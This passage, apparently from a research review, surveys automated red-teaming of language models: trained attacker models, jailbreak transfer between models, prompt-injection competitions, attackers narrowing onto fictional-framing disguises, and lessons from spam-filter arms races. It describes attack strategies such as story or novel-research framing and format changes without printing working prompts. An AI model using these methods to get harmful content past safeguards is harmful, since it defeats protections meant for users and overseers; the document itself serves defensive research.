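Giving each agent its own baseline largely removed the sudden large updates that Feng and colleagues saw with a shared baseline. On a search task with three separate 7-billion-parameter models, individual baselines raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8%. The team with the shared baseline had learned to stop using its search agent on that task. In seven other comparisons, the gain was 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points. These teams weren't under attack, but the results suggest that defenders don't need a shared baseline to learn steadily.

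### Safer teams with unsafe members

AdvEvo-MARL's final teams resisted attacks much better than untrained ones. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models in a complete network. The second measure is the share of members that behaved unsafely at any point, even if the team's final output was safe.

| What the attack changes | Attack success before and after training | Unsafe members before and after training |
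|---|---|---|
| One member's personality | 33.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 2.6% |
| Messages between members, on maths problems | 33.3% → 3.3% | 67.8% → 45.2% |
| The user's instructions, on maths problems | 28.3% → 6.7% | 48.8% → 36.1% |

The final outputs in the last two rows became far safer than the members. Pan and colleagues write that the share of unsafe members stays below 35% in all their tests, but their results go as high as 50.4%. The maths tests have only 60 problems, so each problem counts for 1.7 percentage points.

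The smaller models lost at most 3% in task accuracy, and the larger ones improved on every benchmark. Pan and colleagues also report that defenders trained as a team were up to 12% more robust than defenders trained separately, and that replacing fixed attacks with learning attackers helped about as much against one kind of attack but little against the others. All these tests used existing attack methods, so they don't show whether a new attacker could find one attack that beats all three team members.

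### When it helps for defenders to differ

Whether shared weaknesses are dangerous depends on how many defenders the attacker has to beat. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against each of three assistants.

| | At least one falls | All three fall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical assistants | 10% | 10% |
| Assistants that fail independently | 27.1% | 0.1% |

If all three defenders must approve an action before it happens, differences between them are very valuable. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a related result for majority votes. If the members fail independently and not too often, the chance that the vote fails falls exponentially as members are added.

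If an attacker needs to break only one assistant, for example because all three can read the same private files, using different assistants gives the attacker more weaknesses to look for, and the system can be only as safe as its weakest assistant. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern in models that combine several image encoders, where the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole model.

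### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Defenders might therefore become more alike as they improve, even if nobody makes them share training signals.

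Defenders that share a judge can all learn the same loopholes, and Kim and colleagues also found one source of these loopholes. A model judging other models marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself.

Later work found similar overlap in other tasks:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
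- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on estimation problems, depending on the method. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data.

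Wrong answers to ordinary questions are only indirect evidence about attacks. Chang and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence and separates the effect of the data from the effect of the pretraining run.

| What two models share | Correlation across jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
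| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run made two models more likely to be vulnerable to the same attack than sharing data did. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with the same pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the data. Defenders from separate pretraining runs therefore give an attacker different weak points to find.

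But the protection is limited. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreaks that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The jailbreaks worked 93% as often as on the first model when the second came from a new training run on the same data, and 92% as often when the data also differed. All the models were small, with at most 1 billion parameters, and all the pairs in the table had the same kind of safety training.

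Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters by checking which harmless prompts each model represents internally as similar. No pair of models with very similar representations had weak transfer of jailbreaks. They then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks written for the imitator after this training worked better on the model it had imitated, so the similarity was a cause of the transfer. A company that trains its assistants on each other's answers could therefore spread weaknesses between them even if the training data contains no attacks.

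Models from different companies share weaknesses too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which 464 people planted instructions for 13 models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios.

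Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may make the models seem more alike than they are. But the pattern suggests that training against a strong defender is more likely to produce an attack that works on all the defenders. GPT-Red's attacks on nine frozen defenders did not always transfer, but this is compatible with the pattern because GPT-Red could tailor each attack to one model.

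### Training defenders to fail differently

Image researchers have tried to remove shared weaknesses directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained several classifiers whose average prediction decides the answer. For each classifier, they slightly altered a picture of, say, a cat so that the classifier's internal features resembled those for a ship. They then trained the other classifiers to keep recognising the cat. If $x'_j$ is a picture altered to fool classifier $j$, and $y$ is its true label, classifier $i$ minimises

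$$\sum_{j\ne i}\mathcal{L}_i(x'_j,y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its prediction error. The sum leaves out attacks on classifier $i$ itself, so each classifier can keep its own weaknesses as long as the others don't share them.

Among three classifiers trained this way, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. With an earlier method for making classifiers differ, the figure was 60–70%. Adding classifiers made the group more robust, but it was still weak against attackers who could see all the weights and target the average prediction directly.

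Yang and colleagues therefore combined their method with ordinary adversarial training. The combination was more accurate on unaltered pictures than adversarial training alone and better against attacks designed on other models, but worse against strong direct attacks. They attribute this weakness to limited capacity, since a classifier that uses more of its capacity to differ from the others has less left for resisting attacks on itself.

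Sharing information can also help classifiers cover for each other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, trained three classifiers and gave extra importance to pictures on which the other two disagreed. If those two give the correct label probabilities $h_b$ and $h_c$, a penalty for letting the attack change the third classifier's output counts in proportion to

$$e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}.$$

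With $\mu=1$, the penalty is multiplied by about 2 when the two classifiers' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and by 1 when the attack fools both equally. The classifiers therefore still learn from an attack that beats all of them, which they don't with the group baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the GAN experiments, Li and colleagues' classifiers correctly classified 51.8% of pictures under a strong set of attacks, compared with 44.3% for DVERGE, with about the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attacks also transferred less between their classifiers than with the other methods tested. Sharing the right information can make defenders stronger without making them more alike, at least for image classifiers that vote on the same picture. Neither experiment included an attacker model that learned alongside the defenders.

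### What to share

Training attacks are the strongest candidate for sharing. When an attacker finds a new way to fool the email assistant, the company can train all three assistants on it before the attacker tries it on the others, much as email providers share blocklists. The widely successful attack template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows how useful such a warning could be. However, all three assistants may learn the same narrow fix, and one rewording could then get past them all.

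Sharing attacks probably reduces diversity less than sharing starting weights does. Chang and colleagues' models differed noticeably across pretraining runs even though they learned from the same safety examples. Pretraining each assistant separately would be very expensive, but the company could build the assistants on different existing models. It could also use more than one judge and give each assistant its own baseline.

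The company would have to measure how often the assistants fail together to see whether they are becoming copies of one another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites older work showing that general measures of diversity predict a group's accuracy only imperfectly, and that the reliability of a redundant system depends on simultaneous failures.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. Adapted to two assistants, the measure would be the share of attacks that fool both, among those that fool at least one. If each assistant falls for 10% of attacks, this share is 100% for identical assistants and about 5% for assistants that fail independently, even though the average attack success rate is the same.

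## Why trained attackers lose variety

An attacker's success rate can rise while its attacks become more alike. The usual reward makes this likely, because an attack earns the same reward the hundredth time as the first.

Suppose the attacker has two ways of disguising a harmful request. Setting it inside a story works on 40% of attempts, and asking for the content in another format, such as a list, works on about 17%. An attacker that maximises its average reward will end up writing only stories, even though the other disguise also exposes a weakness. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes this problem and proposes that the attacker instead aim to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. In this example, it would write stories 71% of the time and format changes 29%.

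### One group of 16 attacks

The group-relative advantage described at the start gradually moves an attacker towards a single disguise. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Ten of the attacks are stories, of which four succeed, and six are format changes, of which one succeeds. The mean reward is 5/16, or about 0.31, and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each success therefore has an advantage of +1.48 and each failure −0.67. The advantages total +1.89 for the stories and −1.89 for the format changes. To the extent that attacks of one kind share wording, their probabilities rise and fall together, so the next batch will contain more stories. Stories will then supply more of the successes, and the process repeats.

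Luck can also start the process. If only one of the 16 attacks succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, while each failure gets −0.26, so training strongly reinforces whichever kind of attack happened to work first.

Once an attacker has narrowed to stories that always work, its advantages are all zero, and it gets no signal to try anything else.

### Three runs that ended narrower

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the attacker's loss of variety in three co-training runs with different random seeds. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. A third model with fixed weights judged whether each answer was harmful.

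In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from up to 512 of the attacks that had a nonzero advantage. After every second iteration, the defender trained briefly on pairs of answers. Some pairs taught it to prefer a refusal to the harmful answer it had given, and others taught it to keep answering harmless requests. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

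To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An encoder, a model that represents texts as vectors, placed texts with similar content close together. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after update $u$, the *attack diversity retention* is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava also tried these attacks on the untrained defender to track the attacker's own progress.

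By the end, retention had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked had risen from 4% to 85% in one run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others. Stories and other hypothetical framings made up 14% of successful training attacks in the first three iterations and 63% in the last three. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before retention fell, and retention briefly reached 1.66 in one of them.

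Part of the decline comes from length, because the attacks grew to up to twice their original length and the encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to end the runs after seeing retention drop below the 0.75 threshold, so the statistical tests make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

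Attackers with equal retention can have different mixtures of attacks. One attacker ended with 79% of its successes in a single family, while another had four families with at least 17% each. The second attacker lost variety mostly within families, as its attacks of each kind became more similar.

### With and without a learning defender

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares three runs with the same seed. The first co-trains the attacker and defender as before, the second freezes the defender, and the third halves the attacker's learning rate. The paper measures success as the share of individual attacks that work on the untrained defender.

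| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The learning defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. Slower progress doesn't fully explain the delay, because at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 in the co-trained run and 0.68 in the frozen one, although each average covers only a few checkpoints. In the run with the halved learning rate, retention was high at iteration 12, but the attacker had not yet learned much.

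The true delay may be shorter than six iterations, because each arrangement was run only once and results vary widely by chance. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. In Tava's three earlier co-trained runs, retention at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so the 0.891 in the table is unusually high. The frozen run's 0.496 is still well below all four co-trained results.

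The defender also learned in short bursts of about 12 training steps each. A defender that learned faster might have delayed the narrowing longer. Because a single judge scored every attack, the attacker may have partly learned which answers that judge tends to score as harmful.

One pattern also came to dominate the co-trained run. The most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11, but in 83% to 88% in the last four iterations. Late in the run, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. If 85% of attacks have the opening, the mean success rate is about 60% and the others have an average advantage of roughly −0.17. Tava measured values between −0.12 and −0.18 in iterations 17 to 21. Training therefore discouraged attacks that worked about half the time, because another kind worked slightly more often.

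The defender did not learn to resist recently successful attacks well enough to stop this. An attack that resembled a recent success was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a recent failure, and this gap was about the same just after a defender update as at other times.

All of this is consistent with the reward causing the narrowing, but Tava did not test that explanation by changing the reward or by measuring whether each update made the successful attacks more likely.

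### Improving within a narrow range

An attacker can keep improving as it loses variety. Between iterations 12 and 24, the co-trained attacker lost more than a third of its remaining variety, while its success rate against the untrained defender rose from 50.0% to 83.7%. The attacker trained against the frozen defender came closer to a plateau, since its success rate rose only from 61.1% to 67.3% over the same period.

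By iteration 24, all three attackers could break every one of the 26 test requests within eight attempts, but the success rate of individual attacks still ranged from 53.4% to 83.7%. Success within eight attempts therefore no longer showed the differences in strength between the attackers or their room to improve.

Losing variety can eventually stop the attacker from improving. Suppose the defender learns to resist every attack disguised as a story, but the attacker's other disguises still work 10% of the time. If those disguises make up 15% of its attacks, about 21% of groups of 16 attacks contain a success to learn from. If they make up only 1%, fewer than 2% of groups do. The attacker would then seem to have converged, even though it once used attacks that would still work.

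### AdvGRPO's richer rewards

More detailed rewards don't prevent the narrowing if none of them favours new kinds of attack. Microsoft's AdvGRPO, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, trains the attacker in stages. The attacker first learns to write single-message attacks against a frozen GPT-4.1. It can then either move on to conversations of several messages or begin co-training with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, where the two sides swap turns every 10 steps for up to 500 steps.

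GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge and gives scores from 0 to 10. If $a$ is how closely the defender's answer matches the attacker's goal, $c$ how harmful it is and $d$ how detailed it is, the attacker's main reward is

$$\mathcal A=\frac{a(c+d)}{200}.$$

An off-topic answer earns the attacker nothing, however harmful it is. A second reward scores the attack for keeping to the goal, following an assigned strategy and reading fluently. Attackers that reason before they write earn a further reward for concise reasoning that doesn't turn into a refusal. The defender earns $1-\mathcal A$ on harmful requests and a score for relevant, detailed answers on harmless ones. The program calculates advantages separately for each reward before combining them, so that a reward that varies little between attempts still has an influence.

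This training raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests from 33.0% to 79.5% with a single message, and from 60.0% to 91.0% with several. The version that used several messages also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of these requests against three models it had never trained against.

The defenders improved too, and more so when they trained against the larger attacker:

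| Test of the defender | Before training | With the 7-billion attacker | With the 14-billion attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that succeed | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online that succeed | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

Each defender comes from a single run. In a separate test with three seeds, the WildJailbreak figure had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the larger attacker's advantage is probably real but uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the smaller gain on prompts collected online may result from the attacker's narrow range.

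The paper uses the defender checkpoint from when the attacker's reward levelled off, arguing that neither side improves after that and that further training would only fit the defender more closely to a few kinds of attack. The worry about narrow fitting is reasonable, but the claim that neither side improves would need to be checked by testing each side against saved checkpoints of its opponent.

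### Two remedies that changed only the wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to preserve variety by controlling *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. Low entropy means the model nearly always continues in the same way.

One remedy added a bonus for higher entropy in the first five pieces of each attack, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The bonus was hard to tune, since a maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy from collapsing but at 0.15 the attacker began to write nonsense. The other remedy, *on-policy entropy-flow optimization*, rescales the parts of each update so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it. The two were already almost in balance, so this method had little to correct.

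The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1:

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average distance between attacks on one request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The researchers read the attacks and found that the attacker without a remedy and the one with balanced updates almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also used screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but every attack still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. The bonus lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and the variety it added was mostly in the choice of setting.

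### Rewarding new kinds of attack

A reward for novelty has to measure how an attack works, because an attacker can satisfy a reward for new wording by rephrasing the same trick. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* describes an attacker that was rewarded for differences in wording and responded by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether this matters for the defender, using prompt injections. They compared that earlier attacker, called RL-Hammer, with one called PISmith, which uses an entropy bonus. They then built their own attacker with a reward for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the defender from its task. From these descriptions, a program builds a small dictionary of basic strategies, and a grader then rates how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 to 1.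 If that rating is $E$, a successful attack earns an extra reward in proportion to

$$1-E,$$

and a failed attack earns none. A successful attack that the dictionary explains fully therefore gets no extra reward. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick. The hall of fame in competitive co-evolution discourages cycling in much the same way.

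He and colleagues collected every successful attack from each attacker's training and used reinforcement learning to train defenders on them. They tested the defenders with three kinds of attack that had played no part in the training, and counted the one that succeeded most often. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Attacker | Training tasks on which it succeeded at least once | Success of the strongest test attack on the trained defender |
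|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% |
| PIPETTE's attacker | 70.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer but produced a much weaker defender. PIPETTE's attacker broke slightly more tasks than PISmith and produced the strongest defender. PIPETTE also produced the strongest defender on Llama-3.1-8B, where its figure in the last column was 10.0%, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer and 27.5% for PISmith.

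The strategies the attackers discovered support the same conclusion. He and colleagues built a dictionary from each attacker's successful attacks and measured how well it explained attacks from an outside collection. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE's attacker.

This is the best evidence that variety, as well as success, makes an attacker useful for training, but it has three limits. The final tests used only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE's attacker also supplied the most training examples, which may explain some of its advantage, though PISmith supplied more than RL-Hammer and still did worse. Finally, all three attackers trained against frozen defenders.

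Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, rewarded attacks for using strategies rare in their group and for differing in content from the others. They measured variety as the average distance between attacks, after removing the effect of the topic. It was 0.363 for their attacker and 0.174 for one trained on success alone. Within ten attempts, the two attackers succeeded on 98.8% and 97.1% of requests, respectively. Against three newer models, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies for the same number of successes.

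Rewarding novelty too strongly makes attacks succeed less often. Song and colleagues give the novelty reward only to attacks that already work fairly well. When they removed this condition, variety rose further, but first-attempt success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. Roughly doubling the weight on novelty reduced success within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3%.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a similar problem. In one set-up, penalizing the attacker for similar attacks made its attacks more varied and raised success on unfamiliar goals, but slightly lowered success on familiar ones. When the penalty was added to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed completely, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

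### Whether several defenders would help

OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red is the main evidence that training against more defenders preserves variety in the attacks. But Wallace and colleagues publish no experiment that varies only the number of learning defenders, and nobody else appears to have published one. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention training against a diverse pool of defenders as future work.

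The reward gives some reason to expect a limited increase in variety from training against several defenders. Suppose stories work best on the email assistant, format changes on the contract assistant and false claims of authority on the coding assistant. An attacker that knows which assistant it faces gets the most reward by learning all three. But if stories work slightly better than anything else on every assistant, it gets the most reward by writing only stories, and adding more assistants of the same sort doesn't change that. Variety therefore depends on how much the defenders' weaknesses differ. Pretraining the defenders separately should make their weaknesses differ more, judging by Chang and colleagues' small models.

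Even in the favourable case, the attacker would settle on one kind of attack for each assistant. The email assistant would see only stories, unless the company also trained it on the attacks the other two faced.

Defenders that learn at different speeds could either increase or reduce the attacker's variety. When the email assistant learns to resist stories, the attacker needs a different attack against it. But if stories still earn reward against the coding assistant, the incentive to explore is weaker. The attacker's average success would stay fairly high while it learned little about the assistant that had improved most.

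A fair test would train the same attacker against one, three and nine learning defenders, with the same total number of attacks and several random seeds for each. It would also need a run with nine copies of a single defender, to separate the effect of more defenders from the effect of different ones. It should measure variety separately for each defender, because an attacker that used only one trick per defender, but a different one on each, would still raise the pooled figure. Adding a novelty reward to the run with one defender would show whether an attacker needs several defenders to stay varied.

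## What spam filtering and intrusion detection show about long contests

Spammers and spam filters have been adapting to each other since the 1990s, far longer than any training run has lasted. Every mail provider runs a filter, so each spammer faces many defenders. Researchers have kept millions of spam messages, which offer evidence about what happens after years of adaptation on both sides.

### A spammer with a budget

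Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Their filter uses *naive Bayes*, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word. If $x_i$ records whether word $i$ appears in message $x$, the message's score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{good})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{good})}.$$

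The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold, which is higher when losing good mail is more costly.

The spammer wants to get the score below the threshold while losing as little payoff as possible. Suppose a message is 3 points over, each added word reduces the payoff by 1, and the most innocent-looking words lower the score by 1.2 points each. Three added words are enough, and they reduce the payoff by 3. In the experiments, a delivered message is worth 20 to the spammer, so adding the words is worthwhile. A message 30 points over would need 25 added words, which would take away more than delivery is worth, so the spammer would send it unchanged.

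A filter that knows this can work backwards. Let $A(x)$ be the version of spam message $x$ that the spammer actually sends. The filter replaces the ordinary probability of seeing message $x'$ as spam with

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}),$$

which adds up all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$. A message then looks suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for something that is probably spam.

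Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a good message was counted as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words, at the same cost for each | 481 | 93 |
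| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the second filter also blocked no good mail, while the ordinary filter blocked two good messages. The spammer's disguises helped the second filter because spammers in this game rarely send undisguised spam, so a message that openly looks like spam is more likely to be good mail.

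The results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and the spammer knowing the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call that last assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer first adds words that are rare in spam. The next filter learns that those words are now common in spam, so the spammer switches to other words. The first words then become rare in spam again, so the following filter treats them as innocent and the spammer goes back to them.

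Each new filter was trained only on the latest round of mail, so it no longer caught the earlier trick. Training on an archive of old spam as well might have stopped the cycle, as the hall of fame did for Nolfi and Floreano's robots, but Dalvi and colleagues didn't try this.

### When the game has only one equilibrium

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions under which a game like this has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Christian Kanzow then found a flaw in the proof, and the three published a corrected theorem. Uniqueness matters because, as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, if there are several equilibria and each player aims for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

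In their game, the filter chooses a weight for each feature of a message while the sender chooses how to alter the mail. Each pays a penalty for extreme choices. The filter's penalty grows with the square of its weights, at a rate $\rho_f$, and the sender's with the square of the alterations, at a rate $\rho_s$. The theorem needs three main conditions:

- Both players' losses are smooth and convex, and their options form a bounded convex set.
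- The two losses have the same curvature, although the players' interests don't have to be exactly opposed.
- The two penalties are large enough together. In the version that uses logistic regression, a standard classification method, with every message counting equally, $\rho_f\rho_s\ge 1$ is sufficient.

So if altering mail is cheap for the sender, the filter has to be more cautious for the guarantee to hold.

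Penalties can also decide whether players who take turns will settle. In the game of notices and requests, $x$ was the attacker's position, $y$ the defender's and $xy$ the attacker's payoff. Now charge the attacker $\rho_A x^2/2$ and the defender $\rho_D y^2/2$ for moving away from zero. Within the limits of −1 and 1, their best replies are

$$x=\frac{y}{\rho_A},\qquad y=-\frac{x}{\rho_D}.$$

After each player replies once, $x$ becomes $-x/(\rho_A\rho_D)$. If both penalties are 2, the attacker moves from 0.4 to −0.1 and then to 0.025, so play settles quickly. If both are 0.5, the attacker moves from 0.1 to −0.4 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Zero is the only equilibrium in both cases, but players who take turns converge to it only when the product of the penalties is greater than 1.

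Brückner and colleagues looked for the equilibrium with algorithms that know both players' costs. Whenever the condition held, the algorithms reached the same equilibrium from every random starting point, and they still did when the product of the penalties was a quarter of what the condition required. With smaller products, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria. These results show that a computer can find the equilibrium, but not that real spammers and filters would reach it by reacting to each other.

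The equilibrium filter is like insurance. The table gives results for mail from an email service provider. The *F-measure* combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Mail unchanged | Sender plays the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium version | 0.924 | 0.925 |

A harder test trained filters on old mail and evaluated them on later mail, in 20 successive periods for each of four collections. The equilibrium version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. Real spammers need not follow an equilibrium strategy, so this is good evidence that planning for an adaptive sender helps. The advantage shrank with more training mail, and computing the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long.

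Brückner and colleagues could not reliably estimate the sender's penalty, $\rho_s$, from past mail, because changing it had almost no effect on the filter's performance on the most recent training mail, though it did affect performance on later mail. A provider would therefore struggle to tell whether its real contest meets the condition for a single equilibrium. The model also treats all senders as one player, and there are historical reasons to doubt that simplification.

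### Which spam techniques died out

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of tests for particular signs of spam, to study how spammers' techniques changed. They tracked how often each test matched the spam in a large archive and sorted the results into three patterns. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

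| Pattern over time | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% of tests | 51% of tests |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

About half of the tests fell into the first group in both studies, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. These also count a technique as having died out if it was hardly ever present. Irwin and Friedman also used a different version of the filter, and they warn against comparing the results directly.

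Neither study shows whether filters caused the changes. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues came closer in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010) by running six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. This is much like playing saved attackers against saved defenders.

Most techniques became rarer after a release began to detect them, but some became more common:

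| Sign of spam | Share of spam before detection | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message identifier imitating Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives no domain name | 3% | 9% |

The timing suggests that spammers were reacting to the filters. Except for the oldest release, which had no predecessor in the comparison, each release did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Other causes could have contributed, such as spammers switching mailing software for unrelated reasons.

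Old techniques also came back. Guerra and colleagues found that the spam best detected by SpamAssassin's 2007 release increased in 2010, and suggest that spammers had returned to a tactic that the 2009 release handled poorly. The developers had removed 253 rules between those two releases. They had good reason to remove rules that no longer caught much, but doing so can reopen an old weakness.

### Did spammers' success level off?

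The same data show how much the defenders improved. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. Weighting each release's detection rates by the sizes of the groups gives the approximate share of the whole archive that it caught:

| Release | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

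The filters clearly got better at catching the spam in this archive, although not steadily. But the developers of the later filters had already seen most of these kinds of spam, so the trend is weak evidence of how those filters would do on future messages. The test also included no legitimate mail, so some of the increase could come from stricter filtering. The researchers switched off checks that needed outside information, so the complete filters probably caught more.

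The four groups had different histories. One, with 41% of the messages, contained what Guerra and colleagues call "classical" spam, which even the oldest release caught more than half the time. Another, with 36%, became the most common kind around 2004. The first three releases caught at most 7% of it, but the last two caught at least 99%. That second group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study.

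A third group, 12% of the messages, got past most filters until the 2009 release, which caught essentially all of it. This group began to grow in 2007, when the previous release was already good at catching the most common kind. The last group, 11% of the messages, was mostly from before 2002, and no release caught more than a third of it. Guerra and colleagues think an even older filter had nearly eliminated it, so later developers had little reason to look for it.

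So the contest did not settle at a single level. Spammers went from near-total success to near-total failure against the group that became common around 2004, while other messages got through. Guerra and colleagues conclude that filters face many separate adversaries, some using the latest techniques and others old software. A filter that concentrates on the newest spam may let older kinds back in, so they propose combining old and new filters.

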